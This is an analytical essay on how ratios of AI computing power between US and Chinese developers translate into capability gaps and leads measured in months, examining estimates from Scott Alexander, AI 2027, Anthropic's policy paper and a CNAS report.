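# Translating Compute Ratios into Capability Gaps and Leads in Time

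## Compute ratios, capability gaps and leads in time

Compute means computing power, which AI companies need to train, deploy and improve their models, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026). Most of it comes from specialised chips, especially those of the US company Nvidia, and developers link thousands of these chips together in data centres. Outsiders can roughly estimate how many such chips a company or country has, so comparisons between AI developers often start from a compute ratio, which is one side's computing power divided by the other's.

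A compute ratio doesn't show how much better the models are on the side with more compute, or how long the other side would need to match them. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts US compute capacity at roughly seven times China's and the lead of top US labs at six to nine months. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* pairs a fivefold American advantage with a Chinese lag of three to six months. Five to seven times the compute thus seems to give a lead of only about half a year. This is partly because of how capability grows with compute, and partly because of what the ratio includes.

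### What compute buys

Raw compute is the number of arithmetic operations the chips actually perform, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). For a training run, it equals the number of chips times their peak speed, the running time, and the share of peak speed they reach in practice. Ten thousand chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, running for 100 days at 40% of that peak, perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

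Developers use compute for a model in three phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing and code. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and the training procedure strengthens behaviour that scored well. In inference, the finished model produces answers, and a long chain of reasoning or a hundred attempts at one problem uses far more compute than a short reply. Developers also use compute for experiments that help researchers work out what to do in the next training run.

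Those experiments are one source of algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods and data that let developers reach the same capability with less raw compute. Effective compute is raw compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since some reference date. If a lab's current methods need a quarter of the operations that methods from two years ago needed for the same result, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP counts as 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute, with two years ago as the reference date. A rival with the same chips and the older methods has a quarter of the lab's effective compute, even though the compute ratio between them is 1.

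Capability is harder to measure than compute, and the choice of measure affects every conversion. The measure closest to the training process is loss, the model's average error in predicting text. The loss on each piece of text is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct piece, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one quarter gives 1.39. Some loss will always remain, because text is not fully predictable. More compute can lower only the rest, which is called the reducible loss.

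Loss has little direct meaning for users, so most comparisons rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. Percent correct on a benchmark is a bounded measure because it cannot exceed 100, and two very different models may both score near that limit. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this limit by merging scores from many benchmarks into a single scale. The time horizon also avoids it. This unbounded measure is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated chance of success, usually 50%. A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

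### Logarithmic returns

Across many measures, capability rises roughly with the logarithm of compute. Each multiplication of compute by the same factor adds the same amount of capability. Take an imaginary scale on which ten times the compute adds 10 points. Then

points added = 10 × log₁₀(compute ratio)

and three times the compute adds about 4.8 points, because log₁₀(3) is about 0.48. A doubling adds 3 points and a hundredfold increase adds 20.

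A given compute ratio adds the same number of points at any starting level. Going from 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP adds 4.8 points, and so does going from 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁶, although the second step takes a hundred times as many additional operations. A large ratio therefore produces a limited margin. A developer with ten times its rival's compute is 10 points ahead on this scale, and it would need a hundred times its rival's compute to be 20 points ahead.

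It also follows that the ratio matters here and the absolute difference does not. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, describes US industrial policy and international partnerships as efforts to widen the absolute compute gap with China, while export controls squeeze China's supply. Suppose the United States goes from 10 units of compute to 100 while China goes from 1 to 10. The absolute gap has grown from 9 units to 90. The ratio is still 10, and with logarithmic returns the capability gap is still 10 points. (For the number of AI systems that a country can run at once, the 90 units matter a good deal.)

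A twofold difference in the efficiency of methods changes the margin by 3 points, as much as a twofold difference in chips. If the side with a tenth of the compute has methods twice as efficient, the ratio of effective compute falls from 10 to 5, and the margin from 10 points to 7. If its methods are half as efficient, the ratio rises to 20 and the margin to 13.

Logarithmic returns to compute are an observed regularity, and whether they hold depends on the units used to measure capability. Percent correct cannot keep rising by 10 points per tenfold increase in compute once a model scores 95%. Loss follows a power law, which looks much like a logarithmic curve over a modest range. Time horizon fits least well, because more compute tends to multiply it. If tenfold compute made the time horizon four times as long, a two-hour model would become an eight-hour model, and a ten-hour model would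 become a forty-hour one. Both would gain two doublings, but the first would gain 6 hours and the second 30. People may therefore describe the gap between the same two models as small or large, depending on the unit they use.

### Three ways to state a lead

The capability gap is the difference between two models on a stated measure at one date, so it is not expressed in units of time. People usually want to know how many months ahead a developer is, but that lead can be measured in two ways, which may give different answers.

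The look-back lead is how long ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now. The catch-up time is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present capability. Suppose the leader is at 100 points and gains 15 a year, while the follower is at 90 and gains 10 a year. The capability gap is 10 points. The leader was at 90 points eight months ago, so the look-back lead is eight months. The follower will reach 100 points in twelve months, so the catch-up time is twelve months. By then the leader will be at 115, so the follower will still be behind, and the capability gap will have grown to 15 points.

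The two durations are equal only if the follower makes the same progress as fast as the leader did. The follower may be faster, because published methods, better chips and distillation (training one model on another's outputs) all make that progress easier for whoever comes later. At 20 points a year, the follower in the example would need only six months.

The follower may also progress more slowly, and a shortage of compute is an obvious reason. The Beijing company Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. It expects that interval to stretch to 12 months or more if it loses all overseas computing access, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each release brought the same improvement as before, a doubled interval would halve Moonshot's pace and double its catch-up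 time. The look-back lead of its American rivals would not change on the day of the cut-off, since it depends only on past progress.

Published estimates often do not specify which duration they mean. Wang's six to nine months could be either.

### What the ratio counts

In *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* (Institute for Progress, December 2026), Pilz and Khan project that the top five US developers will have about 10 times as much compute as the top five Chinese developers at the end of 2026. They give an 80% chance that the true ratio is between 6 and 18. Their ratio is 8.1 to 1 when all compute is counted by the user's home country, and 6.2 to 1 when the top five developers in each country are compared by memory bandwidth.

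On the imaginary scale above, a ratio of 10 to 1 is worth 10 points, 8.1 to 1 is worth 9.1, and 6.2 to 1 is worth 7.9. The 80% interval becomes 7.8 to 12.6 points. Taking the logarithm makes the relative uncertainty much smaller. The highest ratio in the interval is three times the lowest, but the largest margin in points is only 1.6 times the smallest.

Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip moves data between its memory and its processor. It matters most in inference, where the chip repeatedly reads the model's parameters from memory as it writes an answer, and often spends more time waiting for data than calculating. Chinese chips do relatively well on bandwidth. IFP's earlier report *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) compared Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, with the B30A, a reduced version of Nvidia's flagship then being designed for the Chinese market.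 The B30A had more than double the processing power but perhaps only 25% more bandwidth. This sort of difference probably accounts for some of the drop from 10 to 6.2. Blablová and Rahman's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* treats data transfer as crucial alongside computational power, and finds that Chinese chips are closing the gap on a range of measures of both.

If compute is counted by the user's home country, a data centre in Southeast Asia rented by a Chinese company counts towards China's total. Moonshot's dependence on overseas capacity suggests that a count by location could miss a significant amount of the compute Chinese companies use.

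A plain count of chips would be worse than any of these. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimated that China might need 300,000 Ascend 910Cs to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s, so a country with B200s could have three times the compute of a country with the same number of 910Cs. Analysts deal with this by converting all chips into equivalents of one chip, but the conversion rate depends on the job. In a separate analysis, IFP found that Nvidia's Blackwell generation had a 1.5-fold advantage over the older H200 in training. In inference, the two ranged from near parity on many workloads to a fivefold Blackwell advantage on the workloads that suit it best.

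Compute ratios also depend on whether they count existing capacity or new acquisitions. In October 2025 IFP estimated the American advantage over China in existing AI supercomputing capacity at about 5:1. For compute acquired during 2026 alone, its scenarios ranged between a 31:1 American advantage, if Washington banned all AI chip exports to China and there was no smuggling, and a 1.1:1 Chinese advantage under the most permissive export policy.

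The ratio of 31 is fragile because China's supply is so small. IFP expected US companies to produce chips equivalent to 6.89 million B300s (Nvidia's flagship) in 2026, with three quarters going to the United States and the rest to its partners. That gives the United States about 5.17 million, 31 times Chinese production of 167,000. If smugglers brought China 4% of the planned American output, or about 276,000 B300-equivalents, China's total would rise to about 443,000. The ratio would then fall by more than half, to 11.7, even if the US supply did not shrink at all. On the imaginary scale, the gap would fall from 14.9 points to 10.7, a noticeable but proportionally much smaller drop.

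Purchases change the stock of compute only gradually. Suppose the United States has 50 units and China has 10, and the United States buys another 50 in a year. The stocks end the year at about 8.6 to 1 if the United States outbuys China by 31 to 1, and 4.4 to 1 if it outbuys China by 4 to 1.

A more basic weakness of national totals is that they don't show how much compute any single project has. AI Futures Project said it expected so short a Chinese lag because the compute concentrated in a single project is what matters. It put Google at about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI at 5 to 10%, the Chinese company DeepSeek at barely 1%, and China as a whole at 15%. In its scenario, China pools two thirds of its share, or 10% of the world's total, in one national project. That project would match or exceed OpenAI's compute, with no change in the fivefold national ratio.

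Ratios between individual labs vary even more than the national ones. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the US compute advantage over China at about 9 to 1, but that of one leading US lab over a Chinese counterpart at only about 3.5 to 1. Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that US labs had one to two orders of magnitude more compute than Chinese ones, or between 10 to 1 and 100 to 1, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. On the imaginary scale, Parrack's lab ratio corresponds to a gap of 5 points and Lin's upper figure to a gap of 20.

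Some of this disagreement may depend on which labs are compared. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry. If so, OpenAI's compute advantage is 3.5 to 1 over a Chinese company with 29% of that industry's compute and 50 to 1 over a start-up with 2%. Parrack's figure is also compatible with the 10 to 1 that Pilz and Khan project for the top five, if the US lab has a fifth of its group's compute and the Chinese company has 57% of its own group's.

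The compute ratio between two labs can differ from the ratio between their models, because each lab may put a different share of its compute into its largest training run. Suppose one lab has ten times the other's compute but puts only a tenth of it into that run, using the rest for customers and experiments, while the smaller lab puts in three tenths of its own. The ratio between the two runs is then 3.3 to 1, and the 10-point margin shrinks to 5.2 points.

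## Ten times the compute as one to two years of lead

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), Scott Alexander estimated that the US had ten times as much total compute as China and equated that with a lead of one to two years, or half to one model generation. A generation here is a step like the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The post contains no calculation for these figures, and Alexander notes that this part of it comes mostly from personal conversations.

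AI Futures Project's forecast from the same year, a Chinese lag of three to six months, looks much lower than Alexander's estimate. The two differ mainly in the ratio they start from. Alexander compares the total compute of two countries, while AI Futures Project compares the largest American project with the largest Chinese one. The estimates aren't independent, because Alexander co-wrote AI 2027, the scenario behind the forecast, with four others.

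### Dividing by the growth rate

Converting a ratio into a length of time requires the leader's rate of growth. Suppose the leader's compute grows by a constant factor g each year, so that t years ago the leader had 1/gᵗ of what it has today. If the leader now has R times the follower's compute, it had the follower's present amount when gᵗ equalled R. Taking logarithms gives

lead in years = ln(R) / ln(g)

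If compute grows tenfold a year, a ratio of 10 is worth one year and a ratio of 100 is worth two.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research organisation updated in November 2026, puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models at 5x a year since 2020. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x. At 5x a year, a tenfold ratio is worth 2.303 / 1.609 = 1.43 years, or 17 months. A fivefold ratio is worth exactly one year, and a threefold ratio eight months. Across the confidence interval, the value of a tenfold ratio runs from 15 months to 20. (At 4.2x a year it would be 19 months, and a threefold ratio would be worth nine.)

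Seventeen months is near the middle of Alexander's range of one to two years. A tenfold increase takes one year if growth is 10x a year, and two years if it is 3.2x.

Alexander's figure in generations also fits. AI 2027 puts GPT-3's training run at 3 × 10²³ FLOP and GPT-4's at 2 × 10²⁵, or 67 times as much. A tenfold increase is 55% of that generation on a logarithmic scale. Generations have since become a poor unit of compute, because GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*.

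Alexander used the conversion to argue that AI safety laws would hardly affect the American lead. The laws then under discussion might add 1 or 2% to the cost of a training run, so a US developer that could have trained a model 10 times as big as China's best could still train one about 9.8 times as big. At 5x growth a year, that difference shortens the lead by less than five days. Alexander also considers the possibility that the cost estimate is too low by a factor of ten, but a 10% increase would still shorten the lead by only about three weeks.

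Alexander contrasts this with chip exports to China, which in one of IFP's scenarios would reduce the American advantage to about 2 to 1. At the same growth rate, a ratio of 2 translates to a five-month lead. The contrast is somewhat overstated, because IFP's ratio covers only the chips that each country adds in 2026, not the total stock.

### Why shared methods shorten the lead

The 17 months is how long ago the leader last had as little compute as the follower has now. The leader's lead in model capability may be different, because the follower trains its models with today's methods.

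Suppose the leader now trains with 10²⁷ FLOP and the follower with 10²⁶. Seventeen months ago the leader also trained with 10²⁶. But if algorithmic progress makes training three times as efficient each year, training is now 4.8 times as efficient as it was then. The follower's new model is therefore much better than the leader's model from 17 months ago.

About ten months ago, the leader had a model as good as the follower's is now. It was then training with 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 2.5 times the follower's current 10²⁶, but its methods were 2.5 times less efficient than today's, so the two differences cancel out.

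For a lag in capability, then, the right divisor is the growth of effective compute. Writing a for annual algorithmic progress gives

lead in years = ln(R) / ln(g × a)

Sharing the methods leaves R unchanged, because the same efficiency gain multiplies both sides' compute. But it changes the divisor, because the leader's past progress came from better methods as well as more compute. With g = 5 and a = 3, effective compute grows 15x a year, so a tenfold ratio gives a lead of 10 months and a threefold ratio gives five. If raw compute grows 4.2x a year instead, effective compute grows 12.6x, and the leads are 11 months and five months.

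Alexander's post also assumes that most advances by one country quickly spread to the other, or that the other steals them. If so, ten times the compute gives a lead of less than a year at these growth rates, which is shorter than he estimates.

Methods may take some time to reach the follower, of course. If they arrive after a delay of d years, the formula becomes

lead in years = (ln(R) + d × ln(a)) / ln(g × a)

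If the follower's methods are six months behind the leader's, a tenfold compute ratio gives a lead of nearly 13 months instead of 10. A one-year lead, the bottom of Alexander's range, corresponds to a delay of between four and five months. The lead reaches the full 17 months only if the follower's methods are also 17 months behind. Dividing by raw compute growth alone therefore gives the right capability lag only when the follower is as far behind in methods as in compute.

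### How fast methods improve

The growth of raw compute is fairly well known, but estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates close to 3x a year. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, which is 2.8x a year. Gundlach and colleagues arrived at about 3x from the falling price of running open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about 4x in 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2x to 6x, based on a 2024 study.

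Newer estimates tend to be higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many models on one capability scale and fits a line relating capability to the logarithm of training compute. Its central estimate is that capability rises by 0.297 units a year when compute stays the same. The line's slope is 0.168 units per unit of ln(compute), so a year of this progress is equivalent to multiplying compute by exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6. Estimates for different model families range from 1x to 50x.

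The lead can also be calculated directly in capability from the same numbers. Ten times the compute adds 0.39 units on this scale. In a year, a fivefold increase in compute adds 0.27 units and better methods add about 0.30, for a total of 0.57. The leader needs 0.39 / 0.57 of a year, or eight months, to cover the gap. Dividing ln(10) by ln(30) gives the same answer.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives a best guess of 10x a year for training as a whole, including reinforcement learning and other work done after pretraining, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. The estimate is uncertain partly because developers often don't publish their training compute, so researchers have few models to work with, and partly because some estimates wrongly assume that all labs have equally good methods at any given time.

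OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3, but it scores far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI infers gains of 2x to 5x a year from this and similar pairs.

The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which studied models from 2023 to 2025. For each capability level, the paper tracked the least compute that any model had yet used to reach that level. That amount fell by a factor of roughly 16 to 60 each year. This measures how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls, so it bears more on catch-up time than on the pace of the frontier. A follower that improved this fast, and whose raw compute also grew 5x a year, would make up a tenfold deficit in about five or six months.

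The table below assumes that raw compute grows 5x a year and that both sides have the same methods at the same time. Only the rate of algorithmic progress varies.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Growth of effective compute per year | Lead from a ratio of 10 | Lead from a ratio of 3 | Lead from a ratio of 1.5 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None counted | 5x | 17 months | 8 months | 3.0 to 5.2 months |
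| 2x | 10x | 12 months | 6 months | 2.1 to 3.6 months |
| 3x | 15x | 10 months | 5 months | 1.8 to 3.1 months |
| 6x | 30x | 8 months | 4 months | 1.4 to 2.4 months |
| 10x | 50x | 7 months | 3 months | 1.2 to 2.1 months |
| 50x | 250x | 5 months | 2 months | 0.9 to 1.5 months |

The logarithm again reduces the uncertainty. If the rate of algorithmic progress rises 25-fold, from 2x to 50x, the lead from a tenfold compute ratio falls only from 12 months to five. In the middle rows, the lead is seven to ten months. The actual lag of Chinese models behind American ones has averaged seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI.

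### What AI 2027's three to six months include

AI Futures Project bases its figure of a fivefold national advantage on an American share of 75% of the world's advanced AI chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) also found that the United States hosts 75% of AI supercomputers, with China in second place. With effective compute growing 15x a year, a fivefold advantage equals a lead of seven months, which is already longer than the forecast.

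The forecast is lower because AI Futures Project expects China to pool its compute and the United States not to. It forecasts that by 2027 the leading American company will have 15 to 20% of the world's compute and the Chinese project 10%. It calls this a conservative assumption. The American lead in compute would be larger if China centralised less or Washington enforced its chip controls better.

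The ratio between the two projects is thus only 1.5 to 2. At 15x growth a year, that corresponds to a lead of about two to three months, roughly half the forecast lag.

The difference remains under AI Futures Project's own growth rates. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, projects that the leading company's compute will grow 3.4x a year, because the world's stock grows 2.25x and the company's share of it grows about 1.5x. AI 2027 attributes about half of current AI progress to better algorithms. If "half" means half of the growth in the logarithm of effective compute, algorithms also contribute 3.4x a year, and effective compute grows 11.6x a year. A compute ratio of 1.5 to 2 then corresponds to a lead of 2.0 to 3.4 months.

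A delay in the spread of methods could account for the rest. When algorithms supply half of all progress, each month of delay adds half a month to the lag. A delay of two months would raise the lower figure from two months to three, and a delay of about five months would raise the upper figure to six. AI Futures Project expects methods to leak. Researchers change employers, companies publish papers, and developers can learn a lot about a rival's model by using it. But it also thinks the United States is probably ahead on algorithms, if either country is.

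In AI 2027, China's new computing centre has about as much compute as a single top American lab, yet China still falls behind in software, so compute explains little or none of that lag. The other American companies are also three to nine months behind the leader, OpenBrain, although they are under no export controls. AI 2027 evidently assumes a gap of a few months between competitors for reasons other than chips, and the leader's use of AI in its own research adds to this gap.

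China's late start also matters. In mid-2026 the scenario puts the leading Chinese company, DeepCent, about six months behind. China has 12% of the world's compute, and the group led by DeepCent has almost half of that, about 6%. Dean gives the American leader 14% for the training run that begins in April 2026. That is 2.3 times as much, which equals a lead of about four months at 11.6x annual growth. But DeepCent's models at that point come from earlier training runs, when Chinese compute was more scattered. For comparison, the real OpenAI has 5 to 10 times DeepSeek's compute, a lead of 8 to 11 months.

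The two estimates from 2025 are easier to reconcile than they first appear. Applying AI 2027's calculation to Alexander's tenfold ratio would give a lead of 11 months. The remaining gap comes mostly from the concentration of Chinese compute that AI Futures Project predicted.

### Where the assumptions matter

The formula assumes that the leader and the follower grow at the same rate. If they don't, it gives only the look-back lead, and the catch-up time will be different. AI Futures Project had some reason to expect a stable ratio. Chinese companies were reportedly spending about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, and the project estimated that sanctions made their compute about 60% more expensive. These figures imply that China was adding compute at less than a sixth of the American rate, which is close to the existing ratio of one to five.

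The growth rate must also describe the same quantity as the ratio. Alexander's ratio compares the countries' total compute, but the 5x growth rate applies to the largest training runs. Total compute grows much more slowly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6x in a year. At that rate, a country with ten times its rival's total compute had the rival's present amount 29 months ago. To get 17 months, one has to assume that the tenfold ratio also holds between the countries' largest training runs.

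For individual labs, 5x a year is easier to defend. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x, and that AI chip performance per dollar has been rising 1.49x a year. If the labs' costs follow chip prices, their compute is growing about 6x and 4.5x a year. These rates may not last, because top labs are growing partly by taking a larger share of the world's compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. If growth slowed, the same compute ratio would mean a longer lead.

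The formula also works only if both labs use the same share of their compute for training runs. Dean estimates that share at 40% for the leading company through 2026 and expects it to fall to 20% by the end of 2027, as research experiments take up more of the total. If the Chinese project stayed at 40%, a leader with 1.5 to 2 times its total compute would have only 0.75 to 1 times its training compute. The formula would then give an American lead of zero or less, which would be misleading because the leader would be using the compute it had moved out of training to find better methods.

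The one-to-two-year estimate depends more on the assumption that both sides share algorithms than on any of these. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether companies with a tenth of the frontier labs' compute can make up the difference through efficiency. To do so, they need efficiency gains that the larger labs don't get.

Epoch AI doubts that smaller companies will invent better methods faster than larger ones. Experiments take up most of the compute at AI labs, and larger labs can run more of them and pay researchers more. Copying is a more promising way for smaller companies to catch up, and it can be quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. But large labs copy from small ones too, and even a company that understood a rival's innovations on the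 day of release might need three months for a new training run. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers, still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying has not eliminated their need for research compute.

Distillation is different because it mainly helps the company that is behind. Epoch AI guesses that it shrinks a tenfold gap several-fold without closing it. If distillation made the follower's training three times as efficient, the effective ratio would fall from 10 to 3.3, and the lead would fall from ten months to about five. Epoch AI admits that the evidence for gains of this size is weak, and the measured gain depends heavily on the benchmark. When developers trained models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, the apparent savings in pretraining compute were several-fold on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and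 more than a hundredfold on a mathematics benchmark.

Shared algorithms may also help the larger developer more. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, with the Transformers behind today's language models. According to Epoch AI's description of the results, a modern Transformer's advantage grew with compute, from 6.3 times the efficiency of an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Most of the measured progress came from the switch to Transformers, and most of the rest came from rebalancing model size and training data.

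This affects the length of the lead. If all measured algorithmic progress came from using a few old ideas at larger scale, a developer's capability would depend only on its own compute. The follower would get no extra benefit from training later, and the tenfold ratio would again be worth 17 months. If half of a 3x annual gain, measured in logarithms, came from scale, the ratio would be worth about 14 months.

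I would not go as far as 17 months on this evidence. The experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the results for frontier models are extrapolated from there to 10²³. The experiments also left out improvements after pretraining, and the estimate of how much better data contributed comes from other studies. Epoch AI thinks better data explains a good part of the progress, which would help smaller developers if they could obtain that data.

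Finally, the formula assumes that capability follows effective compute, which is often untrue of individual models. Epoch AI considers xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 inefficient for their size. OpenAI was short of time with GPT-5, so it put more reinforcement learning and other late-stage training into a smaller model, because doing the same with a larger one would have required more testing and data. One such decision, or the timing of a release, can easily create or erase a lead of a few months. The formula is therefore more useful for an average over several years than for the gap between two models.

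### Anthropic's 12 to 24 months

*2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China in frontier capabilities by 2028. They would have to tighten export controls, stop chip smuggling, close off Chinese access to overseas data centres, and prevent Chinese labs from distilling American models. In May 2026 Anthropic put the existing American lead at several months or more.

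The paper doesn't derive the 12 to 24 months from a compute ratio, but it cites a study that estimated an American compute advantage of about 11 to 1 if the United States strengthened its restrictions. With effective compute growing 15x a year and methods fully shared, that ratio gives a lead of just under 11 months. A delay of about three and a half months in the spread of methods would extend the lead to 12 months, so the lower end of Anthropic's range is plausible if the policy works.

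An elevenfold compute ratio would put a follower only 18 months behind, even if its methods were as old as its overall lag. Under the same conditions, a 24-month lead, the upper end of the range, takes a ratio of 25. Anthropic expects the gap to widen. It cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, or ratios of 25 and 50. But those ratios cover only new production by two companies and leave out the American chips that Chinese labs already own, smuggle or rent.

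Anthropic also rejects the assumption that compute and algorithms are separate. More compute allows more experiments, which lead to better methods, and Anthropic expects this effect to grow as AI models do more of the research. If the effect made American methods twice as efficient as Chinese ones, the elevenfold compute ratio would become a 22-fold ratio in effective compute, or a lead of about 14 months.

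Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends, which would restrict its Chinese competitors' access to chips and to Anthropic's own models. It has accused three of those competitors, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. Its range of 12 to 24 months may still be right, but it is better read as a policy goal than as an independent estimate of the lead that a compute advantage produces.

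The one-to-two-year range is also partly the time China would need to catch up. In the favourable scenario, American labs release much better models in 2028, and China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic describes the American lead in that scenario as still growing, so China would be advancing more slowly than the United States. Dividing the gap by the leader's past growth rate would therefore understate how long China would take to match those models.

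## A tenfold cost penalty as two to three years of delay

*Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Scharre, 2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), projected that US export controls could make training about ten times as expensive for Chinese developers by 2027. They would then reach each frontier capability two to three years late. This earlier projection gives a longer lead than Alexander's one to two years for a tenfold ratio. It is also longer than the ten months that a tenfold increase in effective compute takes at 15x annual growth.

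Scharre's factor of ten is a ratio of prices, so it translates into a tenfold compute ratio only if both sides spend the same amount.

### How the projection works

Scharre relies on three trends measured by Epoch AI. Compute for the largest training runs grows 3.3x a year, doubling every 7 months. Chip performance per dollar grows 1.4x a year, doubling every 2.1 years. Algorithmic efficiency grows 2.7x a year, doubling every 8.4 months. Because compute grows faster than chip performance per dollar, spending on the largest runs must grow by about 2.4x a year.

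Better chips and better methods together cut the cost of a given capability by a factor of 3.75 each year. GPT-4's final training run cost about $50 million in 2022. On these trends, an equally good model would cost $4 million to train in 2024 and $250,000 in 2026. Over five years the cost falls about 740-fold, which Scharre rounds to 1,000.

Costs fell at a similar pace in older cases. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of at least 3.8x a year. The company Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3 two years later at a tenth of the price, a fall of 3.2x a year.

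A thousandfold fall in five years is about 4x a year, or tenfold every 20 months. By simple division, a tenfold cost penalty should therefore mean a delay of 20 months.

The projected delay is longer because the restricted side gets no better chips. Scharre assumes that export controls work perfectly and that Chinese developers are limited to the technology of 2020, the year Nvidia released its A100. By 2027 they would have missed seven years of improvement, or 3.3 doublings, making the same compute ten times as expensive for them. Only better methods could make up the difference, which would take 28 months at 8.4 months per doubling.

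Each year of frozen hardware adds four months to the delay, because chips take 2.1 years to double in value while methods take 8.4 months. The delay is 24 months for a 2026 frontier model and 36 months for a 2029 one. Removing hardware gains from the restricted side therefore fully accounts for the two to three years.

Some of the report's dollar figures don't fit this reasoning. Scharre estimates that matching a 2026 frontier model would at first cost a restricted developer over $10 billion, but only about $50 million by 2030, and attributes the whole drop to better methods. But at 8.4 months per halving, better methods cut the cost only 52-fold in four years, to about $200 million. Reaching $50 million would also require better chips, which the developer supposedly can't get. In the 2028 example, the $120 billion cost should likewise fall to about $2.3 billion by 2032, not $600 million.

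The delay depends heavily on the pace of algorithmic progress. With Scharre's 95% interval for the doubling time, 5.3 to 13 months, the 28-month delay could be anywhere from 18 to 43 months. With Epoch AI's newer best guess of 10x a year, it would be 12 months.

The delay also depends on the follower's budget. After 28 months, a restricted developer can train the model for what the leader originally paid. A developer that can afford only a quarter of that has to wait another 17 months for the price to halve twice more.

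### When compute grows at different rates

Falling costs help the leader too. Pilz and colleagues distinguish an access effect, in which more developers can afford a given level of performance, from a performance effect, in which every developer gets more performance for the same money. If the leader also increases its investment faster than its rivals, its advantage grows.

If the two sides' compute grows at different rates, the ratio itself changes. Let f be the annual growth of the follower's raw compute, with g for the leader's and a for shared algorithmic progress as before. A ratio that starts at R then changes as follows:

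ratio after t years = R × (g / f)ᵗ

The earlier formula, with this ratio in place of R, still gives the look-back lead. The catch-up time depends on the follower's growth instead:

catch-up time in years = ln(ratio) / ln(f × a)

Suppose the leader's raw compute grows 4.2x a year, the follower's grows 3x, and methods improve 3x a year for both. The follower's compute then falls behind by another factor of 1.4 each year. That is roughly what would happen if its spending grew as fast as the leader's but its chips stopped improving. The gap in points is on the imaginary scale where ten times the compute adds 10 points.

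| | Now | In two years | In five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute ratio | 10 | 19.6 | 53.8 |
| Capability gap in points | 10 | 12.9 | 17.3 |
| Look-back lead in months | 10.9 | 14.1 | 18.9 |
| Catch-up time in months | 12.6 | 16.3 | 21.8 |

The compute ratio grows more than fivefold in five years, but neither lead doubles. Each year adds about 1.6 months to the look-back lead and 1.8 months to the catch-up time.

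The CNAS delay is the catch-up time for f = 1, where the follower's raw compute doesn't grow. The follower spends a constant amount on chips that never improve, so it advances only through better methods. This is a harsh assumption, since a developer that could match the leader's budget in 2027 would probably not freeze its spending at that level. If its spending kept growing 2.4x a year, like the leader's, it would reach the leader's 2027 capability in 15 months instead of 28. Its look-back lag in 2027 would be 13 months in either case.

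So even with Scharre's own growth rates, the same penalty can mean a delay of little more than a year. Two to three years is a reasonable estimate for a developer with a fixed budget, but too long for one that keeps pace in spending.

### When both sides slow down

A lead can also lengthen at the same compute ratio if compute grows more slowly. If spending on training stopped growing, raw compute would grow only as fast as chips improve, about 1.4x a year. Scharre projects a similar rate for the 2030s, assuming that spending growth tapers off and chips stop improving around 2031. In that projection, the largest training run uses 4,000 times GPT-4's compute in 2033 and 10,000 times in 2036.

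If one side has a fixed 10x compute advantage and algorithms improve 3x a year, its lead is 11 months when raw compute grows 4.2x a year on both sides. The lead is 19 months when raw compute grows 1.4x a year, and about 37 months if algorithmic progress also slows to 1.5x a year.

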